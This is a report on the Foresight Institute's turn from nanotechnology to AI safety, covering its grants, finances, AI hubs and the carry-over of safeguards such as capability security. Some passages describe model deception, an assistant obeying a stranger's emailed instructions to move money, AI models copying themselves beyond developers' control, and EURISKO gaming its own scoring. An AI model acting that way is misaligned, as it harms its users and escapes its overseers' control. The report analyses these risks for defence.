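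Another grant funded a test of self-other overlap, an idea drawn from research on empathy. To deceive someone, a model has to treat what it knows as different from what the other person knows. The researchers proposed training models so that their internal activity looked similar whether they were reasoning about themselves or about others. AE Studio, the company that developed the method, later reported large falls in deceptive answers from three language models. However, the company relied mainly on a simple test of whether a model would send a would-be thief to the wrong room, and a model that stops lying in that scenario may still lie in others.

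In November 2025 the Foresight Institute announced the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov. The report reassesses the field since the 2008 roadmap and looks separately at recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running the result as a computer model. The institute funded it partly to attract talent and money to the field, and Schons and Freeman both appear among its grantees, so the report was not an independent test of whether the institute had chosen a good subject.

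Emulation may come too late. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. If the largest brain scientists could map doubled in size every year, they would need just over 19 years to map a human one, and they would still have to measure how the cells behave. The institute expects AGI soon, so its criteria favour projects that can reach concrete milestones within one to three years.

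The institute can reply that interfaces and brain-trained models may be useful long before emulation is, and that AI may speed up the scanning. It also treats whether the area will help as an open question. From the start it invited studies of why the area might not help, and one grantee is reviewing whether brain-computer interfaces could make a difference to AI safety within five years.

A second worry is that research on how brains compute could help someone build a more capable AI years before anyone emulates a person. The institute asks applicants to think about differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This advice is sensible but hard to follow in basic research, because a funder cannot choose who learns from a published paper. A human emulation could also be dangerous. Humans have started wars, and an emulation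 that could copy itself and think a thousand times faster would be hard for the rest of humanity to overrule.

### Automated research and forecasting

If AI speeds up the work of AI developers but not of safety researchers, safety will fall further behind. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) therefore offers money for open-source tools that review papers, suggest hypotheses and design experiments. The institute also wants AI systems that continuously forecast technological and global risks, so that people have time to act on the warnings.

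The institute's grantees include Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, and Adam Binksmith of AI Digest. The institute doesn't describe their projects or results. The Metaculus grant presumably belongs in this area because Metaculus does forecasting, but it is little evidence for judging the area.

A program that designs experiments for a safety researcher can do the same for someone trying to build AGI faster. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, considered a similar objection to its own grants for forecasting and reasoning tools. It worried that the grants might produce useful training data or encourage developers to chase higher test scores. It concluded that the benefits probably outweighed these risks, because the sums were modest and the tools applied existing models instead of improving them, but said it might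 change its mind.

The reply is fairly good for forecasting but weaker for automated research. If the sums are too small to speed up AI much, they may also be too small to speed up safety much. Even a tool that helped safety research and AI development equally would have a downside. If a safety problem needs four years of research and dangerous AI is five years away, a tool that doubles the speed of both lets researchers finish after two years, six months before the danger arrives. But a treaty that takes diplomats three years to negotiate would then come too late, although it would have been in time without the tool.

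### Who gets a grant

Staff first check whether a proposal fits the programme and is good enough to consider. In early 2025 they sent proposals that passed to at least three technical advisers and invited the applicants to a 15-minute interview. The institute later removed the three-adviser minimum from its published rules and made the interview optional. In 2026 applicants could also let the institute share their proposals with another funding programme, Lightcone Commons. The institute does not give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback because there are too many of them.

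The institute looks for neglected subjects and says it encourages "speculative, high-risk projects". This can be a good way to spend a small budget, because a funder that backs only safe projects might never have an important success. For example, if a funder gives $50,000 each to twenty projects that each have an independent 5% chance of an important success, it spends $1 million and has a 64% chance of at least one.

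But a subject may be neglected because informed people think it unpromising, in which case the true chance could be far below 5%. In its request on Manifund, the institute named two likely ways for the programme to fail. The first was this risk, that grantees might do good work in areas that turn out not to matter for AI safety. The second was that most projects might be worse than expected or miss their milestones. A funder can find out which has happened only by comparing results with plans. Grantees have to report their progress to the institute, but its public descriptions of their projects are mostly about aims.

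The Foresight Institute has become stricter about openness. In mid-2026 it preferred open-source projects but accepted that there could be reasons not to publish. In its autumn calls, it requires grantees to release their code, data and other outputs. Openness lets outsiders check and reuse the work, but releasing a tool that finds flaws in software could also help attackers.

### The AI Nodes

In November 2025 the Foresight Institute announced that it would open hubs called AI Nodes in San Francisco and Berlin, each with grants, offices, events and its own computers. It worried that computing power, talent and decisions about AI were becoming concentrated in too few hands, which could harm innovation as well as safety.

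In *I. Local Compute*, the Foresight Institute says it would like to fund an AI computing cluster that an ordinary person could set up at home, and a business that could sell such clusters widely. It says that five companies hold 71% of the world's computing power for AI, and that a researcher who rents from them may expose private data, face sudden price rises or lose access altogether. It reports that in 2026 some researchers lost access to models overnight after the American government imposed export controls on those models. People will increasingly need AI to work and pursue their goals, so the institute thinks they will have a real say in the future only if they own some of the machines.

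The argument is strong on privacy and reliable access but weaker on safety, because officials can inspect five companies much more easily than a million homes. A home cluster is far too small to train the most powerful models, but it could run a downloaded model stripped of its safeguards. The institute admits that open computing power "can be dangerous in some ways" and answers that centralisation is dangerous too. Both claims are true, and the choice depends on whether one fears careless or malicious individuals more than companies or governments that nobody else can check.

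When the institute introduced the Nodes, it began to give priority in all its grants to "AI-first" projects, which use AI as their main tool, and to applicants who wanted to take an active part in a hub. Outside exceptional cases, it would not fund applicants who wanted only money. By autumn 2026 it was asking applicants to spend on computing and automation instead of on large teams.

The AI-first rule follows from the belief that safety research has to speed up along with AI. It may also make small grants go further, since $50,000 does not pay a researcher for long. But the rule favours projects that use AI, whatever problem they address. A lawyer studying liability or a mathematician working with pen and paper might contribute more than a team with many AI agents, yet would start at a disadvantage. Researchers who rely heavily on AI also have to keep its mistakes out of their safety work.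 The preference for people who work at the hubs probably makes grants harder to get for good researchers with families or jobs elsewhere, though they can still come to work intensively for short periods.

Both hubs opened on schedule. *A Node Manager's Diary April and May*, by Bradley Royes, gives the official date as 1 April 2026. Royes manages the Berlin hub, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Foresight Institute's *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node* records 267 people at the San Francisco launch party. In Berlin, 84 people had signed up for an open evening before the launch.

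In its first two months, the Berlin hub set aside one day a week for residents to work, eat lunch and discuss their projects together. It hosted a round table on programming with AI agents, the first in-person meeting of Safe AI Germany, and a gathering of people who want to decentralise the web. Kazik Pogoda, a resident, ran a twelve-hour workshop on building AI agents for research. Aurélien Nicolas, a grantee, led an evening on agents that people can trust. He works on cryptographic identities, which would let people tell which agent sent a piece of data and hold the agent's owner responsible. Naomi Brockwell, a resident of the San Francisco hub, came to teach a class on privacy.

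The institute planned a larger workshop in Berlin for July on secure AI that its users control, with speakers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, Peking University and elsewhere. In *Today is a big day for Foresight*, Royes argues that people learn much more from sharing a room than from a video call, and that chance meetings between residents are often the most interesting part of the week. He may well be right, but two busy months of events are not yet evidence that the hub's residents do better research than they would have done at home.

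By autumn 2026 the institute had added a partner hub in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Its latest calls for proposals, which close on 31 October, cover the older subjects and some new ones, including how to decide when people should keep control over a decision and when to leave it to AI. The institute thinks control is worth keeping if it improves the outcome, if giving it up would be irreversible, or if people have a right to it even if keeping it has drawbacks. Elsewhere it fears "oversight theatre", where a person officially approves the machine's decisions but has no real influence over them.

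The institute is also looking for ways to insure against AI disasters. If an insurer thought that a company had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, it would have to charge at least $100 million a year to cover its expected losses. A company that halved the risk could save $50 million a year, which is a better incentive than a voluntary promise. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the company, independently of the government.

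The worst disasters would cost far more than any insurer could pay. If the damage might reach $10 trillion but the insurer could pay only $10 billion, the premium would be about $100 million, a thousandth of the expected loss. The institute wants researchers to study possible solutions, including funds that developers share, bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe happens, and liability for near-misses, which would make companies pay for a small failure when it shows that a much larger one was possible.

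## How large was the shift, and what drove it?

In 2024, the latest year for which it has published accounts, the Foresight Institute spent more on AI safety than on anything else. It also held two nanotechnology events that October and gave its nanotechnology prizes as usual. Most of the money for AI was new, so the institute could add AI safety without giving up its older work.

### From 2005 to 2026

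The table covers about twenty years of the institute's history. The income and spending figures come from its annual tax returns, as republished on ProPublica's page *The Foresight Institute*. ProPublica, an American news organisation, lists the 2005 return without figures, and the 2026 return is not yet due.

| | 2005 | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "Foresight Nanotech Institute" | Gap ("Technology Education" in 2013) | Hopeful futures, AI coordination and selected technologies (late 2018) | Five fields, nanotechnology first | Six focus areas, secure AI first and nanotechnology fourth |
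| Income | Gap | $173,000 | $513,000 | $3.56 million | Gap ($9.36 million in 2024) |
| Spending | Gap | $256,000 | $478,000 | $2.62 million | Gap ($3.75 million in 2024) |
| Grants by field | No grant programme | No grant programme | No grant programme | AI safety | Seven areas, including nanotechnology; division of the money a gap |
| Workshops by field | Gap | Gap | AGI; others a gap | Nanotechnology, AI security, brain emulation, open science, AI for climate; others a gap | Secure AI; others a gap |
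| Prizes | Feynman | Feynman | Feynman | Feynman, longevity, computer security, space | Feynman; others a gap |
| Leader | Gap | Paul Melnyk, president | No president on the tax return; Duettmann research director | Duettmann, chief executive | Duettmann until October, then Peterson as interim president |

The institute was very small before it turned to AI. The Foresight Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 shows no employees and total spending of $209,328. Conferences and other educational events cost $79,091, policy work $44,036 and prizes $22,528. The return lists molecular manufacturing and "transformative nanotechnologies" as the year's focus, and its descriptions of the three largest programmes do not mention AI. Two years later, the president's pay of $70,000 was more than a quarter of the budget.

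Spending then rose from about $403,000 in 2020 to nearly $2 million in 2022. The institute started its AI safety grants only in August 2023, so those grants cannot explain this growth. It held a workshop on AI and computer security in 2022, but the figures on ProPublica do not show which programmes the extra money paid for.

### Where the money went in 2024

The Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) put the year's income at $9.61 million and its spending at $3.75 million. The tax return gives the same spending but an income of $9.36 million, almost entirely because it leaves out $256,000 of gains on investments that the institute had not yet sold.

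The institute left $5.9 million of that year's income unspent, so income is a poor guide to its work that year. Nearly half of the income was cryptocurrency worth $4.49 million, which donors had given for "AI Safety & Endowment".

The AI safety programme cost $1.52 million, or 41% of all spending. This agrees with a letter to supporters in which the Foresight Institute said it had distributed about $1.5 million in AI safety grants in 2024. It is also at the lower end of the annual budget of $1.5 million to $2 million that the institute gave late that year in *New Funding Category Open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants*.

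Grantable's *The Foresight Institute* lists only 11 grants from the 2024 return, worth $779,000. Charities report grants to American organisations, to individuals and to foreign recipients in separate parts of the tax form, so Grantable may have counted only some of them. The $1.52 million may also include the cost of running the programme.

The audit does not list individual grants, so it cannot confirm the $440,000 that the institute said it had awarded to its first ten projects, but the sum is plausible. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023), it had approved two grants by that autumn. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö received $52,682 to study how values form in software agents that model human emotions. Keenan Pepper received $70,000 to build virtual worlds in which trained AI agents might learn to cooperate. The institute had approved a third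 grant a few weeks later, so it probably awarded most of the first ten in 2024.

AI safety's 41% share is measured against the institute's total spending, which includes contractors, lawyers, bank fees and the pay of staff who worked across all fields. As a share of only the direct costs of the AI safety programme, events, awards and other programmes, AI safety accounts for about two-thirds. Even this figure leaves out some AI safety spending, because the cost of the May 2024 workshop on AGI presumably appears under events.

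The institute spent $2.23 million outside its new AI safety programme in 2024, more than it spent on everything in 2022. The audit does not show how much of this went to nanotechnology, but even 13% of it would equal what the entire institute had in 2013, adjusted for inflation. Nanotechnology's share of the budget has fallen a long way since 2013, though the amount spent on it may well have grown.

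The Foresight Institute's fellowship shrank from 60 fellows in 2023 to 43 in 2024. In its appeal for donations at the end of 2023, the institute wrote that applications had doubled while it had less capacity to support fellows, so it could accept only 9% of applicants, down from 30% the year before. Donations for AI safety would not have helped much, because the institute cannot spend them on a fellow who works on molecular machines.

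### Did nanotechnology still come first?

In 2023, Duettmann, who led the Foresight Institute, answered questions on its behalf on the Progress Forum, a website about technological progress. She said that "the bulk" of the institute's fellowship, prizes, workshops and seminars was still in molecular nanotechnology. This is the most direct evidence that AI had not replaced nanotechnology at the institute.

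The institute's progress update from the same year supports only part of the claim. Nanotechnology comes first in its list of five fields, followed by biotechnology, neurotechnology, computer science and space. But each field had one seminar a month and at least ten fellows, which suggests that the institute divided its work fairly evenly. Of the ten seminars highlighted in the update, two were on molecular machines, four on ageing and related biology, three on brains and one on extraterrestrial life.

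The workshops do not show a majority for nanotechnology either. In July 2023 the institute brought sixty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, to San Francisco to discuss AI, cryptography and security. In September it brought sixty to a workshop on molecular systems. It also held workshops that year on brain emulation for AI safety and on open science, and planned one with the Bezos Earth Fund on AI for climate and nature. Duettmann may have meant that nanotechnology received more than any other single field, which is more plausible.

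Her list also left out grants, which the institute had only just begun to award. By 2024 they were probably its largest expense. Nanotechnology could therefore have had the largest share of the older activities while AI safety received more money than everything else combined.

Even so, the institute's work on nanotechnology was more than token. The September workshop was meant to make progress towards tools that could form individually chosen chemical bonds on a large scale, which was Drexler's original aim. In October 2024 Drexler launched a platform for molecular systems engineering at an institute event, and a two-day workshop on designing nanomachines followed. The institute held six workshops that year, covering biology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, space and AI.

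There is less evidence for the period since then. Recordings from 2025 and 2026 on Duettmann's Foresight Institute profile come from workshops on neurotechnology, on AI and biology, and on secure AI, but they include only events where she spoke. In 2026 the institute's website lists secure AI first among its focus areas and nanotechnology fourth. The order may be arbitrary, so it is weak evidence, though it fits the movement of money.

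### The Feynman Prize

The Feynman Prizes are the clearest link with the institute's past, and they still drew 37 applications in 2023. The institute has traditionally given one prize for theory and one for experiment. Stoddart won in 2007, nine years before he shared the Nobel Prize, and the institute cites this as evidence that it recognises talent early.

However, the prizes are small. In late 2023 the institute said the annual prize was $5,000 and that it hoped to raise it to $20,000. Pepper's AI safety grant alone was worth fourteen times the $5,000 prize. In 2024 the institute spent $32,520 on awards of every kind, about a fiftieth of what it spent on the AI safety programme.

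The comparison is a little unfair, because a prize works mainly through prestige and a grant has to pay for research. The institute also held $421,984 in donations for the prizes at the end of 2024. That would fund two $5,000 prizes a year for 42 years, or two $20,000 prizes a year for more than ten. Some of the money may be for the unclaimed $250,000 grand prize, in which case it would run out sooner.

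The prizes are thus likely to continue whatever else the institute does. This makes them poor evidence about its current priorities, since a charity that had lost interest in nanotechnology would still have to spend the money as its donors had asked.

### Nanotechnology as a use of AI

Alternatively, the institute may be keeping nanotechnology as a goal while increasingly treating AI as the means of reaching it, much as Drexler expected in 1986.

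The institute tried the idea of using AI in nanoscale design in 2018, when Goertzel and Schafmeister drafted a proposal for it. The idea later became part of the institute's funding plans. The Foresight Institute's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced a wider grants programme for 2025, covering subjects from AI-automated scientific discovery to molecular simulation. A year later, the institute began to favour projects that use AI as their main tool, in nanotechnology and every other field.

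Science was also moving toward AI. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for building an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Drexler first proposed using redesigned proteins to build assemblers, so nanotechnologists today have good practical reasons to use AI, regardless of what funders prefer.

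This reading fits the 2026 grants quite well but the prizes and workshops less well, because a chemist can win a Feynman Prize without using AI, and the 2024 nanotechnology events did not have AI in their titles. It also leaves out most of the safety programme, such as a grant to study whether AI agents collude, which does not advance work on molecular machines. The institute seems to have added AI safety as a separate subject and, somewhat later, made AI the preferred tool for its other subjects.

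### Why did the institute turn to AI?

The Foresight Institute may have moved to AI because nanotechnology had stalled. By 2006 the American government had set up a large nanotechnology programme that did not include assemblers, and the National Research Council had found predictions about them unreliable. The institute dropped "Nanotech" from its name in 2009 and held a conference on molecular manufacturing and AGI in 2010, which gives this explanation some support.

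But the turn did not last. In 2013 the institute again named molecular manufacturing as its focus, and it did not hold its first regular meeting on AGI until 2017, eleven years after the Council's review. Duettmann also drew the opposite conclusion from the field's troubles, writing that nanotechnology "remains undervalued" and giving this as a reason to stay in it. Disappointment may have made people at the institute more willing to consider other subjects, but Duettmann did not mention it when she explained how they chose their subjects.

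Shorter forecasts for AGI fit the dates much better. They prompted the 2017 meeting, and in 2023 Duettmann cited them as a reason for holding the workshop on brain emulation and possibly reviving the coordination meetings. The person who ran the programmes gave these explanations at the time, and they concern particular decisions.

Forecasts do not explain everything that changed, however. During the same years the institute expanded its work on ageing and space, and in 2023 it was supporting a contest for student teams to build self-landing rockets. Expecting AGI to arrive early is not an obvious reason to do that. Forecasts also do not explain why the institute funded cryptography and brain research instead of general alignment work.

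The institute's stated rule for choosing subjects helps explain the shift. Duettmann wrote that it weighs how much attention an important issue already receives against how much its own community could contribute. A small funder should look for neglected subjects if the first million dollars spent on a subject usually does more good than the hundredth. An extra million doubles the budget of a field that receives one million, but adds only 1% to the budget of a field that receives a hundred million.

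The rule explains what the institute did within AI well, such as its move from governance to security, but is much worse at explaining why the institute took up AI safety when it did. AI safety was far more neglected in 1995 or 2005 than in 2017, and the institute's founders had written about dangerous thinking machines in 1986. By this rule they should have started earlier, unless they thought the subject was less urgent then, in which case the forecasts explain most of the timing.

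The rule is also flexible enough to justify many decisions after the fact. Nanotechnology can count as "undervalued" because few people fund it, and AI security can count because few people combine AI and security, though each field attracts enormous sums. Duettmann described the rule in 2023, after the institute had made most of the choices she used it to explain. The rule may have guided those choices, but her account alone cannot prove that it did.

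### What donors paid for

Donors probably did not prompt the Foresight Institute's work on AI safety. Its income rose from about $279,000 in 2016 to $455,000 in 2017, but ProPublica's figures do not show what the extra money was for. The institute had received far more in 2013, about $814,000, when it focused on molecular manufacturing. In its appeal for 2019, it asked for $30,000 for the AI meetings and $50,000 for workshops centred on nanotechnology. If it had moved into AI to attract donations, it would have been unlikely to ask for more for nanotechnology than for AI.

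Donors matter much more to the size of the programme after 2023. When the Foresight Institute asked for further donations on Manifund, it wrote that it had "received funding" to support projects in its three original areas of AI safety. It did not say who had approached whom, so the institute may have chosen the areas and then found a donor, or a donor's interests may have influenced the choice.

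By the end of 2024 the institute held $4.2 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes, ten times as much as a year earlier.

| Purpose | Amount held at the end of 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation endowment | $2,027,648 | 48% |
| AI safety | $1,424,369 | 34% |
| Feynman Prizes | $421,984 | 10% |
| Fellowship | $340,865 | 8% |

The first two total $3.45 million, about eight times the fund for the Feynman Prizes. However, the donor of the brain emulation endowment may have supported the field for reasons other than AI safety, such as medicine or curiosity about the mind.

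These conditions affect much of the institute's work. In 2024 it met donors' conditions on $3.3 million and spent $3.75 million in total. Its managers still decided which applicants received the money, but they could not have moved a donation for AI safety to molecular machines without the donor's agreement. They had about $1 million in unrestricted donations that year, so they had much less freedom to choose between fields.

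The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its campaigns about the dangers of AI, awarded the Foresight Institute $1 million, according to its grant notice *Foresight Institute* (2023), dated 5 July. The Foresight Institute launched its AI safety grants the following month with a budget of about the same size, so the Future of Life Institute may look like the obvious source of the money.

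According to the notice, however, the money was for Existential Hope, the Foresight Institute's project to describe good futures and bring together people working towards them. A notice with the same title from 19 October, the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), records another $290,000 for Existential Hope and for "tech trees", maps of a field's main groups and unsolved problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records a further $485,000 to expand Existential Hope.

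Some of this money may have reached AI projects. Existential Hope's plans for 2024 included an event where participants would design new institutions to deal with advanced AI. But none of the notices includes money for the AI safety grants, and the similar sums and dates in the summer of 2023 are not evidence of a connection.

Most of the other donors are unknown, because American public charities do not have to publish their names. Granted AI's database entry *The Foresight Institute* traces only $186,000 to three foundations. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the AI money came from one wealthy supporter or many, or whether the same people had earlier funded nanotechnology. If a single donor provided most of it, the programme could shrink quickly when that person's interests changed.

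### A new leader in 2026

Duettmann joined the institute in 2015, was president by 2020 and was chief executive until October 2026. With her background in the philosophy of AI, she may have had a large influence on the shift to AI safety. But Bossmann was president when the AGI meetings began, and the institute expanded in several other fields under Duettmann.

In mid-2026, the Foresight Institute's *About* listed Duettmann as chief executive and Peterson among those who oversee the institute. The current version lists Peterson as interim president and Duettmann as a director. Neither this page nor Duettmann's profile gives a reason for the change.

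Peterson co-founded the institute because of nanotechnology, but she also attended all three AGI meetings, so her past is a poor guide to which subject she would favour. Under her interim leadership, the institute is advertising for a programme manager for computing power, which suggests its work on the AI hubs is continuing for now.

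## Which technical safeguards carried over to AI?

Many dangerous industries use off switches, access controls and records of who did what, so finding them in both nanotechnology and AI doesn't show much about whether they carried over. A safeguard carried over if the same people or texts brought it from the institute's nanotechnology work into its AI work. Without evidence of such a link, the two versions are only similar, and engineers may have thought of each one separately.

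Computer security is the clearest example of a technical safeguard that carried over to AI. Drexler and Mark Miller, who both helped draft the nanotechnology guidelines in 1999, had written about computer security together in 1988.

### Programs that pay rent

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should buy computing resources from one another. They called such systems "agoric", after the agora, the ancient Greek marketplace. Operating systems usually shared out memory and processor time by fixed central rules. Miller and Drexler thought computers were becoming too complicated for this, because the knowledge needed to allocate these resources well was spread among thousands of programmers.

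In their scheme, the owner of a machine charges programs for storage and processing. Each program passes its costs on to its users and may add a royalty for its author. Programs bid for processor time at auction and pay rent for memory, and the system eventually deletes any program that nobody will pay to keep.

Prices would replace many central decisions. For example, a program that has calculated an answer can either store it or calculate it again next time. Storing it is worthwhile if

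rent per hour < requests per hour × cost of each calculation.

If other programs request the answer 20 times an hour and each calculation costs three units, storing it is cheaper than recalculating it at any rent below 60 units an hour. If memory becomes scarce and the rent rises to 80, the program deletes the answer and frees the space.

A market needs property rights, and Miller and Drexler thought computers could protect them better than human society does, because a computer can make theft impossible while the police can only catch and punish thieves. Programmers already used encapsulation, which prevents one part of a program from reading or altering the contents of another. Miller and Drexler regarded this as a kind of property right and wanted to extend it to memory and processor time.

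They hoped agoric systems might speed up AI research by paying people to contribute pieces of knowledge that worked together. The paper wasn't written to protect people from AI, but its method of preventing theft was the part that mattered most for safety.

### A program with one file

That method is object-capability security, a way of building software in which a program can use only the resources it has been explicitly given. A capability identifies a resource and gives permission to use it, like a car key that works for one car, whoever holds it. Computer scientists described the basic approach in 1966.

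On a conventional system, a downloaded program that counts the words in a letter runs with all of the user's permissions. When the user types the letter's name, the program requests the file with that name from the operating system. It could also request the user's tax return, and the system would open it because the user has the right to read it. If the user has 10,000 files, a malicious word counter can read them all.

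In a capability system, the user selects the letter and the system gives the program a capability to read only that file. *Markets and Computation* lists only three ways for a program to gain access to something: its creator gives it access at the start, another program that has access sends it, or the program creates the thing. The word counter started with access to the letter and a way to display a number. It did not create the tax return, and nothing it can communicate with has access to the tax return. It therefore cannot read the tax return, even if its author intended it to and included the file's name in the code.

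The protection would disappear if the user also connected the word counter to a file manager that hands out any file on request, so developers have to check what each program can reach through others. They also need a secure underlying system. Miller and Drexler pointed out that a secure layer on top of an insecure system protects the programs in that layer only from each other. A program running underneath can bypass the layer and interfere with all of them.

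Capabilities also prevent a less obvious failure, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy called the "confused deputy". In his example, a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a directory that contained the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills. In a capability system, the user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

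AI assistants can fail in much the same way. If a stranger emails instructions to transfer money, an assistant with access to its owner's email and bank account may carry them out using the owner's permissions. A capability system could give the assistant access only to the inbox while it sorts the mail. But people want assistants that can do many jobs at once, and one that needs both the inbox and the bank account still has enough access to do harm.

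### From Miller to the Norm Hardy Prize

Miller continued this work for decades. In his doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), he looked for ways to let separately written programs cooperate without damaging each other. He later applied the idea to the institute's two main fears, AGI and nanotechnology. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that a world safe against AGI would already have to be safe against cyberattack, because an AGI could often find the flaws in insecure systems. They also say that an active shield against hostile nanotechnology would need very secure computers, because an attacker who broke into the shield might switch it off or take it over.

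The paper cites Miller and Drexler's work from 1988 and recommends secure computing for both technologies, so it is good evidence of continuity. However, the institute's members brought capability security to both subjects from computer science, and it did not start as a safeguard for replicators. The nanotechnology guidelines recommended that developers encrypt instructions and take "systematic security measures" to protect their designs, but did not mention capabilities.

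Miller hosted the first of the institute's security workshops, according to Foresight Institute's *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop*. He then wrote the report on the second, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (2023), with Duettmann and Peterson, his co-authors on the book *Gaming the Future*. By 2025, the institute's grants programme was inviting proposals based on systems inspired by seL4 and on the principle of least authority, which means giving each program only the access its task requires.

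In 2023 the Foresight Institute announced a prize in Hardy's name together with its AI safety grants. Hardy had built KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system that ran on ordinary commercial hardware. Agoric, where Miller works, was one of the prize's two sponsors. The company shares its name with the 1988 proposal and publishes the papers on its website.

Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* describes an annual award of $10,000, twice what the Feynman Prize was worth in late 2023, for work that helps people use secure systems wisely, preferably without having to think about security. In one example, a user who selects a letter for a word counter also gives the program access to it, so there is no separate permission request to answer.

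The first Norm Hardy Prize went to Covid Watch, a group that designed a way to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. According to Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize Winners 2023*, phones exchanged random-looking codes with nearby phones and stored them. People who tested positive could publish their codes, and other phones checked for matches without telling a central authority who had met whom. The 2025 prize went to researchers who designed a security label for smart-home devices. The institute lists the prize under "Secure AI", but neither project was about AI. The prize shows that the institute still promotes Hardy's ideas, but it is weak evidence that they have made AI safer.

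Capability security has also been slow to spread outside the institute. Peterson and colleagues argue that attackers prefer larger targets, so a small software company can neglect security while it grows, and by the time it becomes a target it can afford to manage the damage. They suggest growing secure systems inside existing ones until they can take over, as personal computers grew up alongside mainframes, and compare this to strengthening buildings against earthquakes whenever the owners renovate. The earthquake comparison somewhat understates the risk of a gradual approach, because AI is making attackers more capable in the meantime, whereas earthquakes are not getting stronger.

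### Machines and programs that copy themselves

The guidelines' central rule forbade replicators that could copy themselves in the wild. Some researchers now worry that an AI model might copy itself to computers its developers do not control and cannot switch off. Copying a file is much easier than building a molecular machine, but the model would also have to obtain its own files, rent or break into computers powerful enough to run them, and start itself there.

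The UK government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has measured some of the component skills. The best models' success rate in controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

Completing a whole job is much harder than completing one part of it. Suppose a model had to complete four steps and its chances at each were independent. With a 5% chance at each step, it would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts, compared with about once in eight with a 60% chance. A model that could retry each step would do better, while one facing alert defenders might do much worse. The results therefore show rapid improvement in relevant skills, but not that a model could spread across the internet.

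This concern closely resembles the one behind the central rule, but it is harder to show that one led to the other. In 2000 Bill Joy grouped intelligent robots with nanotechnology because both might copy themselves. Peterson testified before the House Science Committee in April 2003, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the guidelines helped to shape the list of safety questions in the nanotechnology bill. The House's version of that list also covered the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. These texts discuss the two subjects together, but they do not apply the rule for replicators to AI models. AI researchers also had a closer example of self-copying software in computer viruses. Unless somebody documents a direct link, the similarity is best treated as a resemblance.

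In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) welcomed programs that could copy themselves with small variations, because the market would reward the useful ones. This was almost the opposite of the approach in the nanotechnology guidelines they later helped to draft, which discouraged both mutation and evolution in replicators.

The two positions are compatible if the market's rules hold. Suppose a program's customers pay 100 units an hour in total and each copy of the program pays eight units in rent. Twelve copies would earn about 8.3 units each and survive. A thirteenth would reduce the average to 7.7, and the copies would lose money. A replicator living on whatever it finds in a field pays no rent, so rent does not limit its numbers. An AI model on a stolen computer pays no rent either, so Miller and Drexler's reassurance does not apply to a model that escapes.

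### Keys, records and expiry dates

The guidelines also called for replicators to depend on something external, such as an artificial "vitamin" or broadcast instructions. An AI developer can do something similar by keeping a model on its own servers and sending customers only the answers. Customers never hold a copy of the model, so the developer can stop it by switching off the servers.

In 1988, Miller and Drexler had suggested dividing software this way to prevent illegal copying. They also imagined a sealed box containing a processor and a secret key, originally meant to let authors charge for each use of their software. Encrypted programs could run only inside the box, and sensors would erase the key if anyone tried to open it. An AI model confined to such boxes would depend on the key much as a replicator depends on its vitamin. The institute's 2025 call for proposals included hardened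 hardware, so this idea may also have carried over. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download loses this protection.

The AI counterpart of a replicator's audit trail is a log of the system's actions. A replicator would have kept its own record, but with capability-based security, a separate program can keep the log and let the AI only add entries, not change or delete them.

The counterpart of a termination date is often a permission that expires. Critics of capabilities believed that nobody could withdraw one after handing it over, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro rejected this as a misconception in *Capability Myths Demolished*. The owner of a file can give a program access to a go-between that passes on its requests. If the owner later tells the go-between to stop, the program loses access to the file but keeps anything it has already copied.

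Encrypting the blueprint to prevent mutation is much less useful for AI. Computers normally copy files exactly, so copying errors are a smaller worry than deliberate changes, which anyone who has downloaded a model can make through further training.

### Designed machines and trained ones

Engineers would have designed replicators from a full specification, so they could in principle have checked the plans for machinery that would let a replicator make its own vitamin. Nobody writes a comparable plan of what an AI model will do. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, then test it to see how it behaves.

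Such tests cannot prove that a model is unable to copy itself. Suppose it fails in 300 independent attempts. If its true chance of success were 1%, it would still fail every time with a probability of

(1 − 0.01)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05.

The testers could therefore be fairly confident that the chance of success was below 1%, but a rate just under that would still produce nearly 10,000 successes in a million attempts. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way after the test. A new tool or better instructions might reveal an ability the testers missed.

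*Comparative Ecology* describes an early case of software doing something its programmer had not planned. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO scored its own rules by how "interesting" they were and gave the best ones more processing time. One rule reached the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of every other rule that scored well. Lenat responded by protecting some of the judging rules from change. Miller and Drexler preferred to make rules pay for processing in a currency the rules could not create. A group of useless rules could then pay each other but would eventually go broke without an outside customer. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that this would not prevent fraud, because detecting fraud requires understanding what the seller promised.

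Their remedy limits a program from outside, so nobody has to understand how the program works. Capability security has the same advantage. The word counter cannot open the tax return, even if nobody knows how the word counter works. This makes capability security more suitable for AI than safeguards that rely on a complete design.

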